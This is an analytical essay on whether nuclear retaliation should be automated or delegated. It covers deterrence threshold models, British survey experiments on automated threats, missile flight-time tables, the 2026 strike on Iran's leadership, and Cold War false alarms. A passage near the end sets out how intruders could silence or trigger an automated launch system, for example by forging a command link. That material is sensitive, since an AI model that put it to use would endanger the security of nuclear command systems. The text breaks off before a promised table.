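If an attacker thinks it would lose less from retaliation than it would gain from attacking, even certain retaliation will not deter it. A leader who expects to lose power and be killed anyway might think this way.

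Fear of imminent war causes a different problem, because a country may attack to avoid being attacked. Schelling compares this to a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Schelling asked whether, among rational players, each side's fear would increase the other's. In his first model, both sides know the basic risk that each will attack by mistake or irrationally. Their fears either added nothing to that risk or made an attack certain, rather than building up gradually.

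The threshold model can include this fear. Let w be the attacker's estimate that war will come even if it waits, and D the cost of being struck first. Waiting now has an expected cost too, so the attacker is deterred only when

R × C > B + w × D

Suppose C and D are equal and each is 100 times B. The attacker will then strike if w is greater than R minus one percentage point. If R is 50%, it will strike when it thinks war is more than 49% likely. That threshold rises to 89% if R is 90%, and to 94% if R is 95%.

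In this case the last five percentage points could prevent a war, but only if w, the chance of war, fell between 89% and 94%, and no government can estimate it that precisely. The improvement from 50% to 90% is worth far more. Hidden submarines can provide it if the weapons would not otherwise survive. If the order to retaliate might never come, better command or automation could provide it.

Switching on an automatic system in a crisis may also change w. If w is 90%, raising R from 90% to 95% is enough to deter an attack. But if the opponent sees the activation as preparation for war and raises its estimate to 96%, it still attacks. A submarine already at sea does not send this signal.

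### What the British experiments found

History has no recorded case of a state using an automated nuclear threat to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the effect of such threats in three preregistered survey experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data. They expected an automated threat to seem more believable, and to make people more willing to back down, because a computer has no fear of death to stop it from carrying out a suicidal threat.

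In the scenario, it is 2030 and Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he keeps control of the decision, and in the other he announces that an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

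Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it. They also estimated the risk of an accidental launch if NATO stayed behind the line.

The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the British public, chosen to match the census on sex, age and ethnicity. Each person read about either an automated nuclear threat or a human-controlled one. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. Among those who read about the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% for the human-controlled threat. Support for crossing the line to defend Estonia remained between 42% and 47%. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this was partly because of NATO's duty to defend its members and partly because people suspected Russia was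 bluffing.

In the first experiment, participants given the automated version read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This may have exaggerated the effect, since a real system might have an override. The second experiment, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, removed that sentence and its counterpart in the human version. Participants again found the automated threat more believable. Opposition to crossing the line also moved in the predicted direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

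The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP saw both versions, in random order. Support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat. If automation had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about one time in fifty. But the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, and put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions.

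| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Does automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Does it reduce willingness to cross the line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Does it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

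The mixed results make it harder to say why automation worked when it did. If people back down because they think the threat is more credible, the MPs should also have raised their estimates of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Neither explanation has been tested. The MPs may also have realized what the study was comparing because they saw both versions, although that should have affected their estimates of nuclear use too.

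The researchers had also predicted that automation would make Russia seem more threatening, increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. They did not ask the MPs about these. Among the public they found no significant effect on any of them, perhaps partly because the human threat had already moved opinion about as far as it would go.

The finding on accidents complicates the case for automation. A threat works by making it more dangerous to cross a line than to stay behind it. In the first study, automation raised the perceived danger of crossing by 12.3 points and the perceived danger of an accidental launch by over 13. If those figures are on comparable scales, automation did not make staying behind the line any safer relative to crossing it. Participants still became more reluctant to cross, perhaps because any extra nuclear risk made them cautious.

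*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the overall changes "meaningful but modest". The experiments are good evidence that a machine can make a doubtful threat more persuasive to some people, but much weaker evidence about retaliation for a nuclear attack. In the scenario, Russia is trying to keep conquered territory and would invite its own destruction by using nuclear weapons to do so, so people have good reason to think that a human leader would back away. They have less reason to think so if the leader's own country has just suffered a nuclear attack, and if they already put the chance of retaliation at 90%, automation cannot raise their estimate by 12.3 points. Schwartz and Horowitz also accept that nuclear weapons already seem to deter such attacks.

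The scenario is also one where the exact value of R matters most in the threshold model. Russia threatens "at least one" nuclear weapon, so people could imagine a limited strike, and abandoning an ally would have serious consequences. A planner considering an all-out first strike on a country with hidden submarines faces a far larger C. No version of the experiment included such an attack or compared an automated system with a more survivable force. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the question of whether automation would help a state without a secure second strike to later research.

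### Secret and unverifiable commitments

A secret commitment, such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter, does not change the attacker's estimate of R. Schelling's house buyer gains nothing from a secret bet and may lose the house, and Schelling calls such a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility. Secrecy does less harm to Britain's letters of last resort, because an attacker knows that they exist.

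Proving that an automated system exists is much harder than announcing one. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. The French general Pierre Gallois considered this shrewd deterrence. Schelling was less impressed, and noted that Khrushchev may not have had missiles that could reach Washington.

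Three years later, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if a nuclear missile from Cuba hit any country in the Western hemisphere. This contradicted his policy of matching the response to the provocation. Schelling still thought the statement was not entirely incredible, and that making it must have increased the chance of an all-out response. A leader can therefore make retaliation more likely without automation by publicly promising it, though he can still change his mind.

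Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to find it very hard to prove that they have automated retaliation. A government would not show an enemy the source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders also dislike giving up control, so others may doubt that they have really done so. And a state has a reason to claim falsely that it has automated retaliation if the claim brings an advantage. A successful test would show that the equipment works, as the 1984 test of Perimeter did, but not that leaders have switched it on or given up the power to stop it. Submarines are easier to demonstrate, because other countries can count them in port by satellite and watch their missile tests.

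Some claims to have automated retaliation would be more believable than others. Schwartz and Horowitz think outsiders might find automation plausible in an autocracy that distrusts its own officers, or in a country that was losing a war and had little left to lose. A public statement would put the leader's reputation at stake, and foreign intelligence might confirm the claim from intercepted messages or human sources. Participants in the experiments were told that intelligence agencies had already confirmed the order, so the results don't show whether people would believe an unconfirmed claim.

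Even a doubtful claim can have an effect. Let v be the chance that the attacker gives to the claim being true. Its estimate of retaliation is then

R = v × R(automated) + (1 − v) × R(human)

Suppose the attacker is almost sure that the surviving leaders would do nothing, and puts R(human) at 0.5%. That is too low to deter it, even if its loss from retaliation would be a hundred times its gain from attacking. If it also thinks there is a 10% chance that the automated system is real, and that such a system would retaliate 90% of the time, R rises to about 9.5%, more than nine times the level needed to deter it.

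This supports Schwartz and Horowitz's view that partial belief may be enough, but it weakens the case for building the system. A bluff that the attacker considered 10% likely to be true would deter just as well, at least until someone exposed it. And if a 10% chance of automated retaliation is enough to prevent an attack, so is a slightly higher chance that a person would order retaliation.

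## Whether leadership strikes, fast missiles and cyberattack revive the case for delegation

The case for delegating the decision to retaliate, to officers or to a machine, is strongest where an attack could stop leaders from making it. A fast missile might leave a president too little time to decide. A strike on the leadership might leave nobody to decide, and a cyberattack might give surviving leaders false information or cut them off from their forces. All three threaten leaders' ability to decide or to send the order, rather than the submarines that would carry it out.

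### How many minutes each missile leaves

Lowther and McGiffin worry about shrinking attack times, which they see as continuing a long decline. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15.

Whether a given flight time is enough depends on what the defender has to do in it. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, allows about ten minutes for detection, assessment and briefing. After the decision, sending the order takes about three minutes, and the silo crews and missiles need seven more. If the silo missiles have to escape, an incoming missile with a flight time of T minutes leaves the president about

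T − 20 minutes

to decide. A government that only wants to send a valid order before the capital is hit does not need the last seven minutes of the procedure, so its president has about

T − 13 minutes

The timetable below applies Blair's steps to five weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives the flight time for a missile from a nearby submarine, and Tracy and Wright's *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021) gives the one for a glide vehicle. The cruise missile times are distance divided by speed, for a launch 500 kilometres from Washington at either five times the speed of sound or 900 kilometres an hour.

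| Weapon | Flight time | Detection | End of assessment and briefing | Latest decision to save silo missiles | Latest decision to send an order before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile from Russia | 27 to 30 minutes | Satellite at minute 1, radar at minutes 10 to 15 | Minute 10 | Minutes 17 to 20 | Minutes 24 to 27 |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle from western Russia | About 25 minutes | Satellite at minute 1, radar only near the end | Minute 10 | Minute 15 | Minute 22 |
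| Missile from a nearby submarine | About 15 minutes | Satellite at minute 1 | Minute 10 | Minute 5, before the briefing | Minute 12 |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | About 6 minutes | Uncertain | Too late | Silos out of range | Minute 3, before the briefing |
| Slow, stealthy cruise missile | About 33 minutes | Possibly none | Never, if nobody detects it | Silos not the target | None, if nobody detects it |

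These figures could be off by several minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best in a 30-minute attack, because confirming that the attack is real takes so much of the time. But a 1975 RAND report in a collection published by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that Minuteman silo missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, three minutes sooner than in Blair's timetable. Even at that speed, the missiles could escape a 15-minute attack only if the president decided two minutes before the briefing ended.

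Cutting a weapon's flight time by a sixth, from 30 minutes to 25, halves the time a president has to decide whether to launch the silo missiles before they are hit, from ten minutes to five. Lowther and McGiffin are therefore right that a president who means to fire silo missiles on warning has almost no time to spare, but one who relies on submarines does not have to decide within those minutes.

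Automation would help most against missiles from a nearby submarine. If a machine could detect the launch and choose a response in two minutes, and transmission and launch took ten more, the silo missiles would be gone by minute 12, three minutes before impact. No president could decide that quickly. But the state would have given up human judgement to save weapons it does not need for a second strike if its submarines survive.

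It is also unclear how well the fastest submarine attacks would work against silos. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) studied missiles that fly on a flatter path than usual to arrive sooner. They found that existing submarine missiles could use such a path to hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, but would need a manoeuvring warhead to attack hardened targets.

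Fast missiles are also an old threat. In 1968 a Strategic Air Command history called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. A critique written during Jimmy Carter's presidency granted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but argued that policy should not force him to. Both documents are in the National Security Archive collection. In 1982 the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* judged that Soviet planners who wanted shorter flight times might move a few submarines closer to the United States, but would probably keep to ordinary trajectories.

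A short flight time matters little to a state without silos, as Britain shows. An article on Magzter, a digital newsstand, estimates that a missile would take about six minutes to reach London from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and perhaps ten or more from Russia proper. A prime minister could hardly decide anything in that time. But all British nuclear missiles are on submarines, whose commanders have sealed instructions from the prime minister and can wait for days.

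### Are hypersonic weapons faster?

A few weeks after Lowther and McGiffin's first article, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that Russia's new weapons had not changed the strategic picture. One of them, the Avangard, is a hypersonic glide vehicle. A rocket releases it at high altitude, and it then glides without power through the upper atmosphere, steering as it goes. O'Brien wrote that over a long flight such gliders are slower than ordinary intercontinental missiles, so leaders would have more time. He thought Russia wanted the new weapons to get past American missile defences, a purpose Putin had openly discussed.

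O'Brien also discounted the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Lowther and McGiffin listed among the threats to the command system. A torpedo cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and he thought it unlikely to get far enough up the Chesapeake Bay to threaten the leadership in Washington. It could destroy a submarine base, but some of the submarines would be at sea.

In Tracy and Wright's flight model, a glider takes about as long to reach its target as a ballistic warhead of the same weight launched on the same type of rocket. The glider takes 25 minutes from western Russia to the eastern United States, slightly less than a ballistic missile on the usual trajectory and slightly more than one on a depressed trajectory. It begins its glide about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at 6.1 kilometres a second. Air resistance then slows it,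 and a glider that starts at 6 kilometres a second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. The ballistic warhead coasts above the atmosphere and keeps its speed, but on the usual trajectory it climbs more than 1,000 kilometres, so it travels farther and arrives at nearly the same time.

O'Brien was therefore right about depressed trajectories but wrong about ordinary ones, on which the 30-minute figure is based. A glider leaves the president a few minutes less than a ballistic missile on an ordinary trajectory does. The popular claim that hypersonic weapons halve the warning time is even less accurate. In 2019 the head of Strategic Command told a Senate committee that a hypersonic weapon might take half as long as a 30-minute ballistic missile, or less, depending on where it was launched. Tracy and Wright point out that a 15-minute flight requires a launch much closer to the United States,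 and that a ballistic missile fired from there would also arrive sooner.

Tracy and Wright's model may not fit the newest weapons. It is based on the HTV-2, an American experimental glider that last flew in 2011, and Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether the HTV-2 is a good guide to the Avangard and its Chinese and American counterparts. The model uses a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, which Acton estimated from Pentagon test data in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (2015). This ratio compares the lift that keeps a glider up with the air resistance that slows it down. Tracy and Wright accept that a higher ratio would increase a glider's speed and range.

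However, physics limits how much a better design could shorten the flight. Even without air resistance, a glider would need 20 minutes to fly 8,500 kilometres at 7.1 kilometres a second, the speed at which Tracy and Wright's glider starts to level out after re-entry. That would leave a president no time to save the silo missiles, but in their model a ballistic missile with a light warhead could already cover that distance in about 21 minutes on a depressed trajectory.

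Gliders do more harm to the quality of the warning. Satellites can detect the launch, because the rocket burns as brightly as any other long-range missile's, and can then follow the hot glider. Tracy and Wright calculate that the older American satellites could detect a typical glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and newer ones for nearly all of it. But the glider flies too low for most ground radars to detect it until the last few hundred kilometres, a minute or two before impact. Radar would have confirmed a satellite report of a ballistic missile by minute 15, whereas a president who wanted to launch on warning of a glider attack would have to act on satellite evidence alone.

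An automatic system would have the same difficulty. In their second War on the Rocks article, Lowther and McGiffin cite today's checking of satellites against radar as an example of the redundancy any such system should have. Against a glider, their system would have to either act on only one kind of evidence or wait until it was too late to save the silo missiles.

The six-minute figure in their first article comes from a RAND engineer and applies to hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly low and under engine power for much of their flight, as Wright and Tracy (2025) explain in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 540 kilometres in six minutes, so one launched from a ship or submarine could threaten Washington but could not reach the silos far inland in that time.

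Lowther and McGiffin later write that a president may have "at most, six minutes to make a decision". That fairly describes an intercontinental attack under the present procedure, without any new weapon. But if the whole flight takes six minutes, the missile arrives before the president's briefing would normally begin.

### Cruise missiles near Washington

A slow cruise missile may be more dangerous to the leadership than a hypersonic one, because it may give no warning. It flies close to the ground and has no large rocket plume for satellites to detect. Blair expects stealthy Russian cruise missiles, fired from submarines off the American coast, to reach their targets undetected. The Congressional Budget Office, in *National Cruise Missile Defense*, estimates that a defence covering the 48 contiguous states would cost roughly $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years. Such a defence might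 still fail, because its operators would have very little time to tell a missile from the many civilian aircraft in the sky.

O'Brien answers that Washington faced this threat during the Cold War, when potentially dozens of Soviet attack submarines could have fired cruise missiles at the capital. Lewis and Postol support this account, describing the Soviet SS-N-21 as a slow, low-flying missile that attack submarines carried until Washington and Moscow moved their nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles into storage on land after 1991. They also note that the missiles would remain available in a future crisis. Russia has kept up its skill with similar weapons, firing cruise missiles from submarines, ships and aircraft into Syria from 2015 onwards.

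Lowther and McGiffin worry that an enemy would use such missiles first, to destroy parts of the command system before the main attack. This is a better argument for delegation than the need for speed, since a faster procedure cannot help a president who never learns of the attack. But it supports delegating the decision to someone who is likely to survive. An officer in a command post a thousand kilometres away would learn of the attack without needing a machine that detects explosions.

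O'Brien lists several remedies that leave the launch decision with people. The United States could disperse its leaders, use mobile command posts and build spare communications. It could restore mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One, which would let a president stay longer in a relatively safe place. It could also put letters of last resort on its submarines, but it would then have to give the crews unlock codes and accept Britain's weaker safeguards against unauthorised launch.

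Part of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is to have each new president choose responses in peacetime, which would help even without an automatic mode. They point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would first face the decision during a real attack. Practicing it beforehand would help a president use the few minutes available well, and the president could write down the resulting choices for a successor.

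### The strike on Iran's leaders

On 28 February 2026, an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in Tehran. Israeli and American officials said the attack targeted him and other senior political and military leaders (Axios, 2026, *Israel targets Khamenei, top leaders in bid to bring down Iran's regime*). The Associated Press reported the same day that Iranian state media had confirmed his death (Gambrell, Lidman and colleagues, 2026, *Iranian Supreme Leader Khamenei dies after major attack*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists among the dead the head of the defence council, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the leader of the armed forces, the defence minister and at least a dozen other senior officials.

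The attackers had spent years learning how to find Iran's leaders. Williams (2026), in *'Thought they'd never be caught'*, gathers the details from several newspapers. Israel had hacked traffic cameras around the leadership compound years earlier and used them to identify the guards and their routines. The CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and learned that he would attend a meeting there that Saturday morning. Israeli jets took off about two hours before their missiles hit.

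Al Majalla's *Israel's long penetration war pays off*, citing the Financial Times, reports that mobile phone towers near the compound had been selectively disabled, so calls to warn the security staff could not get through. About 30 missiles then struck the compound. Attacks on leadership and communications can therefore be parts of the same operation, and a planner who estimates the risk of each separately and multiplies the two will underestimate the chance of both happening together.

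Khamenei made the attackers' work easier by being in his own compound in the middle of the capital that morning, though he had reportedly gone to a bunker during the war with Israel in June 2025. Several of the people who might have taken charge were also killed. Meeting in one place makes it more likely that all the leaders die. If five leaders each face an 80% chance of being found and killed, the chance that all five die is about 33% when they are in separate places and their fates are independent, but 80% when they are in one room.

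Naming successors in advance only partly solves the problem. The news site PAN.am cites reports that Iran had designated successors for Khamenei and other officials, yet the country took a week to name his son Mojtaba leader. By July he had still not appeared in public. President Trump claimed that later strikes had killed the people who met to choose new leaders. If an enemy can keep hunting successors, the daily chance that one of them gets an order through will fall, and waiting will repair less of the damage than it would if that chance stayed constant.

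The strike is good evidence that a capable intelligence service can find leaders, even those who take precautions. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker could disarm a nuclear state. Iran had no nuclear weapons and no missile submarines, so Israel and the United States did not have to stop a nuclear second strike. Killing the same number of officials in Moscow or Washington would leave every submarine at sea intact. The attacker would also have to immediately stop anyone else with authority from reaching a working transmitter. In Tehran, hours passed before the outside world knew whether Khamenei was dead, and Iranian officials at first insisted that he had survived. That uncertainty is tolerable in a conventional war, but it should be a strong reason not to attack for a government that would lose its own cities if it had missed someone.

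The attackers also used conventional weapons, which weakens the case for automation. A system like Perimeter, whose sensors detect nuclear explosions, would not have responded to the strike. To deter a conventional attack on the leadership, a state would have to connect its trigger to the leader's death or to a loss of contact with him. An assassination or a broken telephone network could then start a nuclear war. North Korea seems to have accepted part of that risk in its constitutional changes, which Bulin describes as a likely response to the strike on Iran in *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*.

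Unlike an automated trigger, a human deputy who learns that a conventional missile has killed the president can find out who fired it, look for the next person in line and decide that nuclear weapons are the wrong response. But the deputy must be away from the president when the missile hits, and must be able to prove to the crews that a launch order is genuine.

### False data, lost satellites and broken links

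Unlike a missile strike, a cyberattack may go unnoticed. An intruder could alter the data a government uses to judge whether it is under attack, or block the links that carry its orders. Submarines at sea would keep their missiles in both cases, but their crews might receive no order, or one from leaders who had been deceived.

O'Brien expects an enemy to flood American sensors with misleading data before and during a crisis. In his view, Lowther and McGiffin's comparison with the board game Go hides this difficulty, because a Go program always has accurate data on where the pieces are. Human analysts are used to reports that contradict each other, while automated systems often perform poorly even with clear ones. O'Brien does not cite a test of any real warning system, and people also fall for deception, so his argument does not prove that a machine would do worse. The burden of proof should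 still fall on those who want to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that it would do better than people.

Missing data are as much of a problem as false data. Some of the satellites that warn of a nuclear attack also help conventional forces, a problem that specialists call entanglement. Tracy and Wright recall that American early-warning satellites routinely detected launches of Iraq's short-range Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. An enemy in a conventional war would therefore have an ordinary military reason to blind such satellites, and the United States could easily mistake their loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

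Designers of an automatic system would have to decide in advance how it should respond when it stops receiving data. If it treats the loss as an attack, a jammed satellite could start a war, but if it ignores the loss, an attacker could prevent retaliation by cutting off the data first. The designers could leave the decision to a person, but then retaliation would again depend on someone being alive to make it. O'Brien similarly asks how a system that ignores lost data would do its job any better than the people it replaced. A government with submarines can wait for other evidence, such as whether any of its cities have been hit.

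Attacks on communications would affect both human and automatic orders. Lowther and McGiffin distinguish the "thick line", the full set of links the command system uses in peacetime, from the "thin line" that is supposed to survive an attack. The very-low-frequency broadcasts to submarines should be harder to hack than most links because a submarine only receives them. An intruder would have to reach the transmitter, the aircraft or the computers that compose the message. A second transmitter that shares no equipment or software with the first would help both kinds of order.

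Outsiders cannot say how likely such an intrusion is. The hacked cameras in Tehran are weak evidence, since a traffic camera is a much softer target than a nuclear command network. Successes against ordinary or simulated networks, whether by human hackers or AI systems, call for the same caution. A network with no outside connection denies attackers most of the feedback they would get on a connected one, where they can explore, see what works and try again. But isolation is never complete. Such networks still need software updates, spare parts and maintenance staff, and the Stuxnet program reached isolated machines in an Iranian nuclear plant more than 15 years ago, probably on removable drives.

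The case for automation is stronger in warning and defence than in the launch decision. Lowther and McGiffin cite the view that machine learning could help protect command networks against cyberattack. O'Brien uses a historical example to argue for using software to sort intelligence. In 1962, American analysts had a photograph of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and another of it unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the two until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. American commanders had meanwhile been planning to bomb and invade the island. A program that matched the photographs in time would have given them strong evidence of nuclear warheads there, and people would still have decided whether to attack.

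### The trigger as a target

An automatic trigger would be one more system for an intruder to attack. An enemy planning a first strike would want to disable it, and somebody else might want to set it off. Rules that protect against one danger tend to increase the other.

Suppose a trigger has three inputs, such as a satellite, a radar and a set of explosion sensors, and an intruder has a 10% chance of gaining control of each, independently of the others.

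| Rule for launching | Chance that the intruder can silence the trigger | Chance that the intruder can set it off |
|---|---|---|
| All three inputs must report an attack | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any one input is enough | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The two-out-of-three rule is a good compromise only if the inputs are independent. If all three run the same software, an intruder could take control of all of them through one flaw, and every figure in the table would become 10%. Using algorithms of different designs, as Lowther and McGiffin demand, would help against this, but not against an intruder who got into the part of the system that counts the votes or the data that all the algorithms read. Intruders also look for such shared parts deliberately, whereas random faults affect them only by chance.

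Perimeter's two conditions, a nuclear explosion and the loss of every link to the General Staff, illustrate the problem. An attacker who could forge a single live link would have prevented the system from activating even after Moscow was destroyed. Cutting all the links in peacetime would have met one condition, leaving only the explosion sensors and the bunker crew to prevent a launch on a false signal. There is no public evidence that anyone tried either attack, but an enemy with detailed knowledge of the system would have had good reason to try forging a link.

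The main enemy has little reason to set off a trigger aimed at its own cities. A third country or a terrorist group might, if it wanted two nuclear states to destroy each other, and so might an insider. The enemy could also set off the trigger by accident. Its hackers might break into the system in peacetime to learn how to disable it, and change something they do not understand. Or the owner may find the intruders first and conclude that an attack is coming, because an attacker would sensibly start by disabling the trigger.

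Silencing the machine is the greater danger for deterrence. If a government relied on the machine and let its human arrangements for retaliation decay, an enemy that secretly disabled the machine could expect little retaliation. An enemy that wrongly believed it had disabled the machine might attack, and both countries would be destroyed. A government that keeps its deputies, transmitters and sealed orders in working order is less exposed to this danger, but also has less need of the machine.

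People and their procedures are also vulnerable to hacking, since a forged order with the right codes could deceive an American crew. Britain's sealed orders are much harder to exploit, because nobody can change a handwritten letter in a submarine's safe by radio. To make a British commander open that letter by mistake, a hacker would have to make every frequency the crew could receive seem silent for days, as if the country had been destroyed.

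## Accidental launch, and how it weighs against the gain

During the Cold War, a test program, a faulty chip and a falling piece of a rocket each caused a false warning of attack, and each time people realised the mistake before anyone fired. An automated system would have received the same signals. Whether such a system makes a state safer depends on how often it would treat false warnings as real and how many attacks it would prevent.

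### How often warning systems go wrong

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate inquiry, gives the fullest official count of false alerts and describes three levels of emergency conference. When sensors pick up something that might be a missile, duty officers at the main command posts hold a missile display conference. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, assesses the data. If its commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior officers. The third level, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president.

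| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

A possible threat therefore appeared about every four days, and the duty officers nearly always dealt with it themselves. The satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also detect other sources of heat. NORAD could only estimate that computers and communications equipment added perhaps two or three false messages a year, because nobody had kept records of such errors before June 1980.

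The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. Including it is probably an error, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, places the incident below that level.

### False attacks inside the computers

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack intended for testing got into NORAD's live warning system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the apparent attack as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on the explanation Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected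 nothing. Officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, who received some data directly from the sensors, noticed the contradiction within a minute. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes.

By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Blair gives a longer time for what he calls the two scariest alarms. He says that crews took eight minutes to cancel them and lost their jobs for exceeding the three-minute limit. Brown wrote within days of the event, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

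Nobody ever established exactly what had gone wrong. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force then moved its testing to a separate $16 million facility, which should prevent that particular mistake from recurring.

The cause of the alarms in June 1980 was clearer. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, so they could check that the line was working. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

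The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes the sequence of events on 3 June. The screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false report, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen later showed 200, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. It took 33 minutes to end the alert completely.

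The duty officers suspected an error from the start. Hart and Goldwater list three clues: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed no missiles.

A machine could have used some of these clues. After the incident, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors, and a computer can easily follow that rule. The less obvious clues are harder to program, because someone has to think of them in advance. After 3 June, NORAD installed software to recognise the error automatically, but the software missed the fault when it returned three days later, and bomber crews started their engines again.

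Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because only people could order a response and the people involved had judged correctly. They were less sure that the same staff could have recognised a real attack that began with a burst of bad data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. This is a fair argument for automation, since a machine does not get used to false alarms unless someone designs it to. But for the same reason, a machine would have taken a false display of two thousand missiles seriously.

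### Alarms with something real behind them

On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit and identified it as a missile launched from a submarine. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979), a White House military aide who was on the call about the alert, describes hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The predicted point of impact was in the sea, 150 nautical miles off Oregon. No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact passed, and the officer in charge decided not to raise the alarm further.

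Waiting helped to settle the question, as it would under a policy of riding out an attack before retaliating. That autumn Odom also argued against launching silo missiles on warning. According to the National Security Archive, he considered the warning systems "just not good enough" and objected that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) explains that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, and only the estimate of where the missile was going caused alarm.

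The public evidence on the Soviet and Russian alarms is thinner. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, usually attributed to a satellite that registered sunlight on clouds as missile plumes. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a computer error and did not pass it on. Schwartz and Horowitz write that if he had, the leadership might have retaliated immediately. That may overstate how close the world came to war, because Soviet plans had long favoured waiting for explosions and no single leader could order a launch. But Petrov kept a false report from reaching people who would have had only minutes to assess it.

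In January 1995, Russia's warning system reacted to a research rocket launched from Norway. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *New Paper* counts this as one of the times the United States and Russia came close to nuclear war by mistake. Russia did not launch, and after a false alarm reaches a country's leaders, it would still take several decisions to start a war.

### Which alarms would have set off a trigger

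Whether an automated system would have launched during these alarms depends on the evidence it required. The table compares a trigger that acts on a single sensor or a processed warning report, one that requires satellites and radars to agree, and one that requires both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. The entries are judgements, since nobody ran these alarms through such a system.

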